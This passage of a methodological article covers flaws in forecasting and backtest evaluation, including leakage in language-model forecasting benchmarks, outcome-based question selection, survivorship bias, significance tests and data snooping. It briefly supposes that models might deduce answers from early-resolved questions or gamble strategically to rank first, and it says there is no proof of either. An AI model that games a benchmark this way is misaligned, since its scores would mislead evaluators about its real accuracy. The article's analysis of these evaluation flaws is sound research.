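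Paleka and colleagues found published test sets with questions that had resolved early, which could let a model deduce their answers. These made up at least 3.8 percent of the set that Halawi and colleagues used, including a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They made up at least 10 percent of a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024. If a model deduced all these answers and would otherwise have scored 0.20 on them, its average Brier score would improve by about 0.008 on the first set and 0.02 on the second. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model did this.

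Early resolution distorts scores even if the forecaster deduces nothing from it. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever Lehmann collected the resolved questions before the last deadline had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted.

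He then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of them (1.7 percent) had deadlines after he collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which was statistically significant.

Testers can bring the bias back when they sort questions by how long the questions took to resolve. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that the group that resolved quickly will include many events that happened sooner than anyone had reason to expect. Setting the as-of date by counting back from the actual resolution causes a similar problem. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used each market's price from just over 24 hours before the market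 resolved. If the event was unscheduled, nobody knew at that point that it was a day away.

### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms produce too few questions for some purposes, so researchers also have language models write questions from news articles. For example, a model reads an article from November 2024 and writes a question that somebody could supposedly have asked in October.

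News articles mostly report things that happened. Suppose there are 1,000 possible events, each with a 1 percent chance, and ten of them occur. Newspapers report all ten and one of the 990 that didn't occur. A question writer working from these articles produces ten questions with the answer Yes and one with the answer No. A forecaster who correctly gives each event 1 percent gets a poor Brier score of 0.89, while one who says 91 percent every time gets 0.08.

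The questions also tend to be too specific. Paleka and colleagues examined a set that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from daily news. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October, and the detail suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the questions in the set are like this, though they call the estimate subjective.

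To measure how far such hints reveal the answers, they trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones. The model received no news and could not have learned the outcomes. It correctly answered over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions (guessing would give 50 percent) and up to 80 percent of the four-choice questions (guessing would give 25 percent). On questions that people had written in advance, its accuracy was only 55 percent for Metaculus and 59 percent for Manifold, another forecasting platform.

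A partial fix is to add copies of each question, altered so that the answer is reversed. This balances the answers, but the questions remain oddly specific. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions whose answers are names or places, which removes the bias towards Yes. The model that wrote the questions was instructed to avoid hints, and a second model then checked for them. More than 40 percent of the selected questions still leaked information about the answer and needed rewriting.

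Even a carefully edited question can reveal that something happened. One of their questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their forecaster could only search news published at least a month before that date, so the question may have been its best evidence that Ukraine was about to change prime ministers.

#### What selection does to the best forecast

The effect of selecting questions by their outcomes can be calculated. Suppose the tester includes a fraction *a* of the questions that ended in Yes and a fraction *b* of those that ended in No. For an event with true probability *p*, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is then

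*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)),

which equals *p* only if *a* = *b* (or if the outcome was certain). For questions that can only resolve early as Yes, *b* is zero and the best forecast is always 100 percent. In the news example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1/990, which turns 1 percent into 91 percent. The Brier score no longer rewards honesty, even though it is strictly proper on an unselected set.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this formula and shows its effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible predictions, and another added 2.5 to each of them. Over all the outcomes, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. On only the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the first had an error of 2.12 and the second 1.61, so the forecaster who added 2.5 appeared better.

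Selecting questions by the forecast does not cause this problem. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 30 percent of the events to which it gives a 30 percent chance will happen, even if the tester looks only at those events.

### Companies and funds that disappeared

In finance, selection by outcome often happens when a database drops companies or funds that have closed. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, note that funds usually disappear because they performed badly. A backtest that uses today's list of funds therefore leaves out many of the worst investments available during the test period.

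In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues measured survivorship bias in 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. Including only the survivors raised the average annual return by 0.07 points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with sample length because a fund tends to close after several poor years. A fund with a bad year usually still exists at the end of a one-year sample, but it may have closed by the end of a longer one, which removes its bad year from the data.

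Tests of language models can have the same bias. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which was zero. A program that writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce this question, because newspapers rarely report the revenue of closed companies.

Picking well-known companies has a similar effect. The FinCAD tests of trading models covered Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. These companies are obvious choices today partly because their shares rose so much. A tester choosing five companies in 2010 might well have picked others.

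### How HINDCAST chose its markets

HINDCAST, a benchmark that lets models search a frozen Reddit archive, started with 3,427 Polymarket markets that had resolved as Yes or No. Ye and colleagues reduced these to 216 in two steps, both of which used the outcomes.

The researchers wanted markets that Reddit users had discussed beforehand. For each market, the model Qwen3-32B wrote five search queries for each side and labelled the posts it found as strong, weak, irrelevant or contrary evidence. It then rated the market by how well the earlier posts supported the side that had won, and the researchers kept only markets with the top rating. The paper is not entirely clear about whether strong posts for the losing side could also earn a market that rating, which would weaken the resulting bias.

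Choosing questions after their answers are known can make search appear to help when it doesn't. For example, a model without search might say 50 percent on each of 100 markets, for a Brier score of 0.25. With search, it gives 70 percent to whichever side the posts favour, and the posts favour the eventual winner in 60 markets and the loser in 40. Its score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25, so search doesn't improve it. If the tester keeps only the 60 markets where the posts were right, the score with search becomes 0.09, while the score without search stays at 0.25.

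The real gains were much smaller than this, and even these come from a set of questions chosen in a way that favours search. They show that search helps on questions for which the archive contains good evidence for the right answer, but a forecaster in real use can't know in advance which questions those are. All 216 markets had received the top rating, but when Qwen3-32B itself searched the archive as a forecaster, without knowing the outcomes, it found strong evidence for only about 100 of them. This may be because evidence is easier to recognise when one knows the answer.

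The second step roughly balanced the outcomes. Of the 3,427 markets, 83 percent had ended in No, so a model could have scored well by nearly always predicting No. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues chose 106 markets that had ended in Yes and 110 that had ended in No.

Balancing the numbers of Yes and No answers can also make search look useful. Suppose 17 percent of markets resolve Yes, and a model without search gives Yes a 17 percent chance in each one. Search raises each forecast to 37 percent, because fans post more than sceptics do. This makes the forecasts less accurate across all the markets, but they score better on a balanced set, where half the answers are Yes.

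| Set of markets | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool, 17% Yes | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Balanced set, 50% Yes | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The same uninformative enthusiasm makes forecasts worse on the original pool but better on the balanced set. On HINDCAST's Billboard questions, models with search wrongly treated fans' excitement as evidence, which suggests that this happens in practice.

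This selection also distorts measured calibration. The final set contains 18.4 percent of the markets that ended in Yes and 3.9 percent of those that ended in No. If these rates applied equally to easy and hard markets, then by the formula above, 67 percent of the selected markets that a well-calibrated forecaster had put at 30 percent would have ended in Yes. The forecaster would therefore appear to badly underestimate the chance of Yes, and a developer who adjusted a model to fit this set would make its real forecasts worse.

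In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by checking only whether their news archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, whichever side it supported. But they also removed events where the market already gave a very high probability to the outcome that occurred. If a well-calibrated market gives each of 100 events a 97 percent chance, this filter could remove the 97 or so that happened and keep the three or so that didn't, which makes the market look less accurate than it was. The market still beat all 12 models they tested, so here the bias strengthens the conclusion.

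### Rules for choosing questions

A tester should admit a question only if every possible answer could be known by now. This means selecting questions by their scheduled deadline, not by when they resolved. The rule excluded only 35 of Lehmann's 2,018 Metaculus questions, but it is much more restrictive for long horizons. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, and nobody can score these fairly until 2038. If the agency had published a probability for each year, testers could already score the years that have passed, so Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts in that form.

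The rule also limits tests of language models on events after their training cutoffs. Horizons in these tests are already short, and the rule excludes questions whose deadlines have not passed, even if the events have already happened.

Testers should also fix their selection rules before looking at the outcomes, and the rules must not use the outcomes. HINDCAST's selection was automatic, but it still depended on which side had won. It is safer to write questions from documents that existed on the as-of date, such as court calendars and release schedules, and to use lists of companies from that date. Many of these questions will be dull, and some will be impossible to resolve.

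Popularity filters need the same care. Paleka and colleagues found that, in each month they studied, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters. A filter that removes them loses many reasonable questions, especially short ones. It can also favour questions that became interesting later, unless the tester counts only people who had forecast by the as-of date.

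Repairing questions written from later news means discarding an even larger share of them. Chandak and colleagues started with 744,963 drafts and kept 52,183, or 7 percent. Some of that loss came from choices unrelated to leakage, such as removing questions with numerical answers.

Finally, a tester should keep the natural share of Yes answers or report how the selection changed it. A forecaster who gives every question the set's base rate *b*, the overall share of Yes answers, earns a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which varies greatly between sets. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports a base rate of 15 percent for questions that ForecastBench took from forecasting platforms. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40 percent of which ended in Yes.

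| Set | Share of Yes | Score from always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, platform questions | 15% | 0.13 |
| HINDCAST, original pool | 17% | 0.14 |
| Kalshi questions | 40% | 0.24 |
| HINDCAST, final set | 49% | 0.25 |

On the Kalshi questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 and was the only model to beat the base rate. The same score would be poor on the ForecastBench questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the models' scores alongside the base rate's. On its Polymarket questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate. Three of the four had training cutoffs later than that date, so leakage may have improved some of these scores. The baseline is slightly generous because it uses the exact share of Yes answers, which nobody knew in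 advance.

Keeping the natural base rate requires more questions. At 17 percent Yes, a set of 216 would contain only about 36 Yes answers, and a tester who wanted 106 would need about 630 questions. The tester can instead balance the set and weight the scores to restore the original shares of Yes and No. In HINDCAST, each Yes would count for about 0.34 of a question and each No for about 1.63. These uneven weights make the average noisier, so the 216 markets would provide roughly as much information as 150 equally weighted ones. Weighting would correct for the balancing but not for the choice of markets where Reddit had supported the winner. Avoiding that bias would require selecting again from the original pool without using the outcomes.

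## How much evidence a test period contains

After reweighting, HINDCAST's 216 markets contain about as much information as 150 ordinary questions. Whether that is enough to rank two forecasting systems depends on how far apart the systems are, how much their scores vary from question to question, and how many of the outcomes come from separate events.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, compares two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey has the lower mean squared error, 1.80 against 1.92, but one of the two would have the lower error in any given sample even if they were equally good. The test that he and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

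It starts from the loss difference. For each period or question *t*, the tester scores both forecasts and subtracts:

*d*(*t*) = loss of forecast 1 − loss of forecast 2.

The loss can be the squared error, the Brier score or almost any other measure. If the two forecasters are equally good, the expected value of *d* is zero. The test statistic is

*z* = average of *d* / standard error of that average.

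In a large sample, two equally good forecasters produce a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time.

The test assumes only that the loss difference is covariance-stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay the same throughout the test period and the correlation between two differences depends only on how far apart in time they are. This assumption is about the differences, so the tester doesn't need to know how the forecasts were made and can apply the test to surveys, market prices and secret commercial systems.

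Two forecasters' losses can change over time as long as they change together. In a recession, both may grow while the gap between them stays about the same. Diebold recommends plotting the differences in loss to check for trends and breaks.

The standard error must account for correlation between neighbouring differences. The shop owner's ten forecasts of three-month sales cover only twelve months. Neighbouring forecasts share two of their three months, so one surprising month affects up to three errors, and the record holds only four separate quarters. A robust standard error adds the estimated correlations between nearby differences. To compute one, the tester regresses *d* on a constant and selects the software's robust option. Adding an indicator for recessions to the regression shows whether one forecaster's advantage depends on the state of the economy.

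### Two hundred questions

Suppose system A beats system B by an average of 0.01 in Brier score on 200 yes-or-no questions, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the questions are independent, the standard error is 0.15 / √200 = 0.0106, and

*z* = 0.01 / 0.0106 = 0.94.

Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 35 percent of the time. With about 860 questions, the same average difference would give a test statistic of 1.96. Even with that many questions, a system whose true advantage is 0.01 would miss this threshold half the time, because its measured advantage would fall below 0.01 about as often as above it. Detecting the advantage 80 percent of the time takes about 1,760 questions.

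Now suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, such as five questions about the same central bank meeting, and the loss differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. For groups of size *m* with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The 200 questions then provide about as much evidence as 67 independent ones, and *z* falls to 0.94 / √3 = 0.54. Equally good systems would differ by at least this much 59 percent of the time. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can average the five differences in each group and run the test on the 40 averages.

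Even an unlimited number of questions on those 40 events would raise *z* only to 0.60.

### How long the test period has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how large an improvement has to be before a test of a given length can confirm it. He simulated pairs of error series from equally accurate models and recorded how far apart their mean squared errors were by chance. Converted into percentages, his results give the smallest cut in mean squared error that is significant at the 5 percent level:

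| Errors of the two models | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| Correlation 0.9, and each model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |

Ashley concludes that confirming a 20 percent cut, which would please most forecasters, typically takes more than 100 observations. Fewer are enough when the two models make nearly the same errors, because the shared part cancels in the comparison. For a rival to GDPNow tested on the same fifty-six quarters, the threshold would be a cut of about a third if the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and a little under a fifth if it were 0.9.

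Ashley checked these thresholds on real forecasts. One study had compared a simple statistical model of US share prices with two naive forecasts over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. The model's mean squared error was 8 percent lower than that of a constant-growth forecast, a difference significant only at the 22 percent level on the Diebold–Mariano test. Its error was 16 percent lower than that of a no-change forecast, which was significant at the 6 percent level, so 24 years of data were barely enough to detect an improvement of that size.

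A single outlier can also make the result of a short test look more convincing than it should. Two models of US wheat consumption differed only in whether they used the Chicago or the Kansas City wheat price. Over 16 quarters, the Kansas City version had a 19 percent lower error, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors to see how much the result could vary, gave significance levels between 0.3 and 3 percent. But both models had made one enormous error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement was 15 percent and the typical significance level rose to 8 percent. An outlier that large also makes the assumption of constant variance implausible.

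### When the forecasts come from estimated models

The 1995 test takes the forecasts as given, but economists mostly use it to compare models whose coefficients they have estimated themselves, with some error. West (1996) worked out how this estimation error changes the test. The error matters little when the test period is very short compared with the estimation sample, but otherwise the tester may have to adjust the test for it.

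The noise causes most trouble with nested models, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. Mark's exchange-rate models, for example, turn into the no-change forecast when their coefficients are zero. Suppose the true relationship is

*y* = β*x* + *e*,

where *x* and *e* both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The small model ignores *x* and always forecasts 0. The large model estimates β from *R* observations and forecasts with the estimate, whose variance is about 1/*R*. The expected squared errors are

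small model: 1 + β²

large model: 1 + 1/*R*.

The large model therefore forecasts better only if β² is greater than 1/*R*. With 100 observations, β has to exceed 0.1. If β is 0.05, the large model is the true one, but with 100 observations its expected squared error is 1.0100, compared with 1.0025 for the small model. The two models have equal expected error at 400 observations.

Whether *x* is related to *y* and whether using *x* will improve the next forecast are different questions, and they need different tests. An economist who wants to know whether a theory is right tests whether β is zero, and the ordinary Diebold–Mariano thresholds are wrong for that hypothesis. If β is zero, the large model's expected loss is higher by 1/*R*, so it can match the small model only by chance. As the estimation sample grows, the two forecasts also become identical and the variance of their loss difference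 shrinks to zero, which violates the test's assumption. With the usual thresholds, the test therefore rejects the small model too rarely when it is true, and often misses a real relationship. Clark and McCracken worked out thresholds for this case, which depend on the number of extra predictors and on how the tester splits the sample.

Clark and West instead correct for the noise in the large model's forecasts. They add the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts to the large model's measured advantage. In the example, this squared difference averages 1/*R* when β is zero, which exactly offsets the large model's expected disadvantage.

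Someone choosing a model for next quarter cares about accuracy at the sample size available. Clark and McCracken (2009) developed a bootstrap test for this case in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*. Its null hypothesis is that the larger model's extra coefficients are small but not zero, so that the two models are expected to forecast equally well. In the example, with 100 observations, that means a β of 0.1.

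Giacomini and White (2006) treat the estimation window as part of the forecasting method. With a rolling window of 100 observations, estimation noise persists however long the test runs, so it belongs in the comparison. Equal accuracy then means that the two methods, noise included, have the same expected loss, and the ordinary thresholds apply again. Their test can also use current conditions, such as whether the economy is in recession, to predict which method will do better next. This is usually closer to what the reader of a backtest wants to know.

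A holdout test may need an impractical amount of data to evaluate a model with many predictors relative to the data. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* shows that full-sample tests cannot measure such a model's expected future accuracy, while a holdout test can, but only if *P*²/*T* shrinks towards zero as the data grow, where *P* is the length of the test period and *T* that of the whole record. With a longer test period, the test measures the accuracy of the model estimated on the shorter training sample rather than on the whole record.

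The condition describes very large samples and gives no exact cutoff, but it is hard to reconcile with Ashley's advice to reserve at least 40 to 80 observations for testing. With *P* = 80 test observations, the full record would have to be much longer than *P*² = 6,400 observations. Quarterly US GDP data since 1947 contain only about 320.

### Whether holdouts are worth their cost

A holdout is the part of the record that the tester excludes from estimation and uses for scoring. Holding out data makes the estimates noisier and leaves few outcomes to score. Economists have argued for decades about its benefits.

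Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee made the classic case for holdouts in 1980, in a study of whether advertising affects consumer spending. They wrote that a sound test of predictive ability "must rely primarily on the out-of-sample forecasting performance". They worried that a researcher who tries many models will find one that fits past data by accident. Many economists came to treat a relationship that fits the full sample but fails on a holdout as probably spurious.

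#### The case against

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that this reading is often wrong. An ordinary full-sample test already allows for the small improvement in fit that an irrelevant predictor produces. It gives too many false alarms when a researcher tries several predictors and reports the best one as if it were the only one. A researcher can do the same with a holdout by looking at the result, swapping the predictor and running the test again. If the researcher raises the threshold to allow for the search, both kinds of test produce the right rate of false alarms in large samples.

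The remaining difference between full-sample and holdout tests is statistical power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists. Inoue and Kilian simulated the large-sample behaviour of both with a slow-moving predictor, like those used in research on share prices and exchange rates. They varied the strength of the relationship and the share of the data used for estimation, from 30 to 70 percent. Full-sample tests had more power than four kinds of holdout test in every case.

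Inoue and Kilian then added an irrelevant candidate predictor and adjusted every test's threshold to account for the search over predictors. A full-sample test that used theory to predict the sign of the coefficient still beat every holdout test. A full-sample test that allowed either sign beat the holdout tests with a single split, but sometimes did worse than those that re-estimated the model every period. They conclude that economists may have wrongly rejected many forecasting models because of weak holdout results. They caution that their results describe large samples and that the comparison depends on the data.

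Diebold reaches a similar view of model comparison by another route. A tester can estimate how a model would do on new data by taking its error on the full sample and adding a penalty for its size. With *k* coefficients and *T* observations, two standard criteria multiply the mean squared error as follows:

Akaike criterion: *e*^(2*k*/*T*) × error

Schwarz criterion: *T*^(*k*/*T*) × error.

With 100 observations, adding one predictor must cut the full-sample error by about 2 percent to pass the Akaike criterion and by about 4.5 percent to pass the Schwarz criterion. Both criteria use all the data. Choosing the model with the smallest holdout error, like using the Schwarz criterion, eventually picks the true model if that model is among the candidates, but it takes more computation and probably does worse in small samples.

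Diebold still finds holdouts useful for showing how models performed in particular historical episodes. One study he cites used them to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. He adds that such comparisons require the data vintages available at the time, which researchers rarely use.

#### The case for

Clark (2000), in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, simulated the search for predictors that worries critics. In each run, an automatic procedure started with many candidate predictors and dropped the unhelpful ones. Clark then tested the resulting model's forecasts against those of a smaller benchmark model, using later data that the search had not used. Most of the tests had roughly the right false-alarm rate despite the search, and relatively good power.

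This doesn't contradict Inoue and Kilian, because Clark's procedure chose the model without using the test period, while their researcher changes the model after seeing the holdout score. A holdout therefore protects against overfitting only while it is unused, which outsiders usually can't check.

Hansen and Timmermann argue in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, that a holdout still gives some protection after a researcher has used it. Irrelevant predictors improve the fit on the estimation data but make forecasts on new data worse. In their example, where the noise has a variance of 1, adding *k* irrelevant predictors reduces the total squared error by an average of *k* on the estimation data and increases it by an average of *k* on new data. A large model that wins on new data has therefore done so despite a disadvantage.

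In their simulations with 50 observations, they set the threshold so that a single model with four irrelevant predictors beats the true model on the estimation data 5 percent of the time. If a researcher tries every set of four from a pool of 25 predictors, the chance that at least one beats the true model rises above 70 percent. On new data, that chance reaches 5 percent only after the researcher has tried all 4,845 sets of four from a pool of 20.

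This protection comes from the same noise that makes holdout tests weak at finding real relationships. Much of the protection disappears if the tester adjusts for the noise of large models, as Clark and West do. A holdout also lets the researcher try several split points and choose the most favorable, which Hansen and Timmermann found can more than quadruple a 5 percent rate of false alarms. They recommend reporting both full-sample and holdout results, since a model that does well on the holdout but poorly on the full sample has probably been lucky.

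#### Relationships that change

The two sides differ most over unstable relationships. Suppose a predictor worked until 1985 and has been useless since. Inoue and Kilian criticise the holdout because a test on later years may miss this relationship, whereas a full-sample test will detect it if there is enough data. Their criticism is right for someone studying economic history, but the holdout is more useful for someone choosing a forecasting model today, because a relationship that ended in 1985 won't improve the next forecast. Hansen and Timmermann also argue in favour of holdouts that a sequence of past forecasts shows when a method worked and when it stopped.

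The case against holdouts is therefore strongest when the analyst wants to learn whether a relationship exists and can estimate every model on the full sample. A backtest usually has a different aim, and for many systems a full-sample comparison isn't possible. Nobody can compute a Schwarz criterion for a panel of experts or for a commercial language model that searches the web, so the tester has only forecasts and scores. The Diebold–Mariano test was meant for that situation.

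### Outcomes that share one cause

The groups of five questions were a mild case, because the 40 groups were independent of each other. Sometimes a single event affects nearly every question in a test. If every pair of loss differences has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over *n* questions is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single difference. The second term shrinks as the tester adds questions, but the first doesn't. With σ = 0.15 and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error can never fall below 0.034. The advantage of 0.01 from the earlier example would never produce a *z* above 0.3, however many questions the tester added.

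Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who answers questions about US politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster works out a probability for each question under either winner and averages the two. A gambler assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. The gambler has a roughly even chance of doing very well or very badly, so gambling is the better strategy for finishing first.

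People do this in contests. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models use such strategies, since their answers are often inconsistent with each other. But even without such strategies, if a tester ranks many systems with different political biases, the top system is likely to be one whose bias happened to match the result.

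#### A toy model

Paleka and colleagues model the problem with coin flips. Before the test, somebody secretly flips a fair coin. Every question then has a two-thirds chance of ending in Yes if the coin landed heads, and a one-third chance if it landed tails. Before anyone sees the coin, the right probability for each question is one half.

Three forecasters take part. One bets on heads and always answers two thirds, one bets on tails and always answers one third, and the honest one always answers one half. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. These are the expected scores per question, with the equivalent Brier scores in brackets:

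| Forecaster | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | −0.64 (0.222) | −0.87 (0.333) |
| Bets on tails | −0.87 (0.333) | −0.64 (0.222) |
| Honest | −0.69 (0.250) | −0.69 (0.250) |

Averaged over both sides of the coin, the honest forecaster scores better than each gambler, −0.69 against −0.75. With enough questions, though, the honest forecaster almost always finishes second, because one of the gamblers is right. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, so honesty gives the best expected score but not the best chance of finishing first.

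A significance test on a single test period makes this worse. Suppose the coin lands heads and the test has 200 questions. The gambler who bet on heads beats the honest forecaster by an average Brier score of 0.028, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.157 per question. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is

*z* = 0.028 / (0.157 / √200) = 2.5,

so the test would declare the gambler significantly better. The robust standard error can't correct this, because the hidden coin lands only once and the data contain no variation in it. What the test shows is that the gambler was better given that the coin landed heads, which is true but no help in predicting the next test.

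#### Several test periods

Paleka and colleagues propose scoring forecasters on several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because questions that resolve in spring and autumn 2025 both depend on the 2024 US presidential election if the forecaster answers them in September 2024. If the as-of date for the autumn questions is February 2025, the winner is already known, so the election result is uncertain only for the spring questions.

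In the toy model, a gambler must guess the coin correctly in more than three quarters of the periods to beat the honest forecaster's average Brier score. The chance of this is 50 percent with one period, about 6 percent with four and about 3.5 percent with eight. The tester should treat each period's average score difference as a single observation, so four periods with 200 questions each count as four observations instead of 800.

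Four observations are very few, and the months available for testing current language models may hold only one or two as-of dates with clearly separate news. Some events also span several periods. The COVID-19 pandemic affected most questions about 2020 and 2021, so a forecaster who guessed its course correctly could have done well throughout both years.

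## Testing many systems on the same past

A significance test assumes that the developer ran one comparison and would have reported it whatever the result. Developers usually try a version, look at the score, change something, and try again on the same test period. Once a score has guided a choice, the test period is no longer unseen, and the final version's score partly reflects how long the developer searched.

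White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, uses the term data snooping for choosing or judging models on the same data more than once, and compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler writes only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them again. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may pay for the eleventh. The record looks to them like a perfect live test because every forecast came before its outcome, but they can't judge it without knowing about the other 10,230 people.

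### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Finance has the clearest arithmetic for this problem, based on the Sharpe ratio. The ratio is a strategy's mean excess return (its return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note) divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Analysts annualize a monthly ratio by multiplying it by √12. A strategy with a mean excess return of 0.5 percent a month and a standard deviation of 2 percent has a monthly ratio of 0.25 and an annual ratio of 0.87.

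A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck moves the measured one up or down. Over *y* years, the measured annual ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 for five years. Only a longer record reduces this error, so switching from monthly to daily data doesn't help.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of *N* independent worthless strategies will look. In standard errors, the expected best is approximately

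(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, *e* is 2.718 and γ is 0.577. For 100 strategies, the two positions are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard errors. Over five years, that is an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.53 × 0.45 = 1.13. If somebody had tested only that one strategy, the result would look convincing, because a single worthless strategy does this well only about once in 175 tries.

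| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data needed to keep the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy. They write that trying more almost guarantees finding a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest. This overstates a real risk, since the best of 45 worthless versions would reach 1 in only about 44 percent of searches.

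A researcher can easily try more than 45 versions. One popular rule holds a share whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. In a companion paper, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) count at least five adjustable settings in the simplest version of this rule: the two averaging periods, the thresholds for buying and selling, and the loss at which to give up. Applied to thousands of securities, these settings allow billions of backtests. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an online demonstration that generates random returns and searches for the best days of the month to buy and sell. After a few hundred attempts, it finds strategies that look highly profitable but disappoint on new data. Choosing a system that fits the accidents of the test period is called overfitting.

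### Correcting for the search

#### White's Reality Check

White's method asks how well the best model would have done if none of the models were better than a simple benchmark.

1. For each model, calculate how much better than the benchmark it did on each day of the test period, and average the differences. Record the best average.
2. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, using the same days for every model.
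3. Recalculate each model's average on the artificial period and subtract its original average. This removes any real advantage and leaves only luck.
4. Record the best of these adjusted averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the best adjusted average exceeded the real best.

Drawing the same days for every model preserves the similarities between their results. Chance affects a hundred near-copies of one model in roughly the same way, so testing them all counts as little more than testing one.

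White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He took 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use and built every possible model with three of them, 3,654 in all. Each model forecast the next day's return on 758 days between June 1991 and May 1994. The model that predicted the market's direction best was right 54.7 percent of the time, against 50.8 percent for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model tested, and 0.20 under the Reality Check. For the model with the lowest squared error, the p-value rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

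The models overlapped heavily, so searching through all 3,654 was less damaging than 3,654 independent tries would have been. A p-value of 0.0036 would rise to 0.20 after about 63 independent tries. By the same arithmetic, the search for the lowest squared error was equivalent to only about four.

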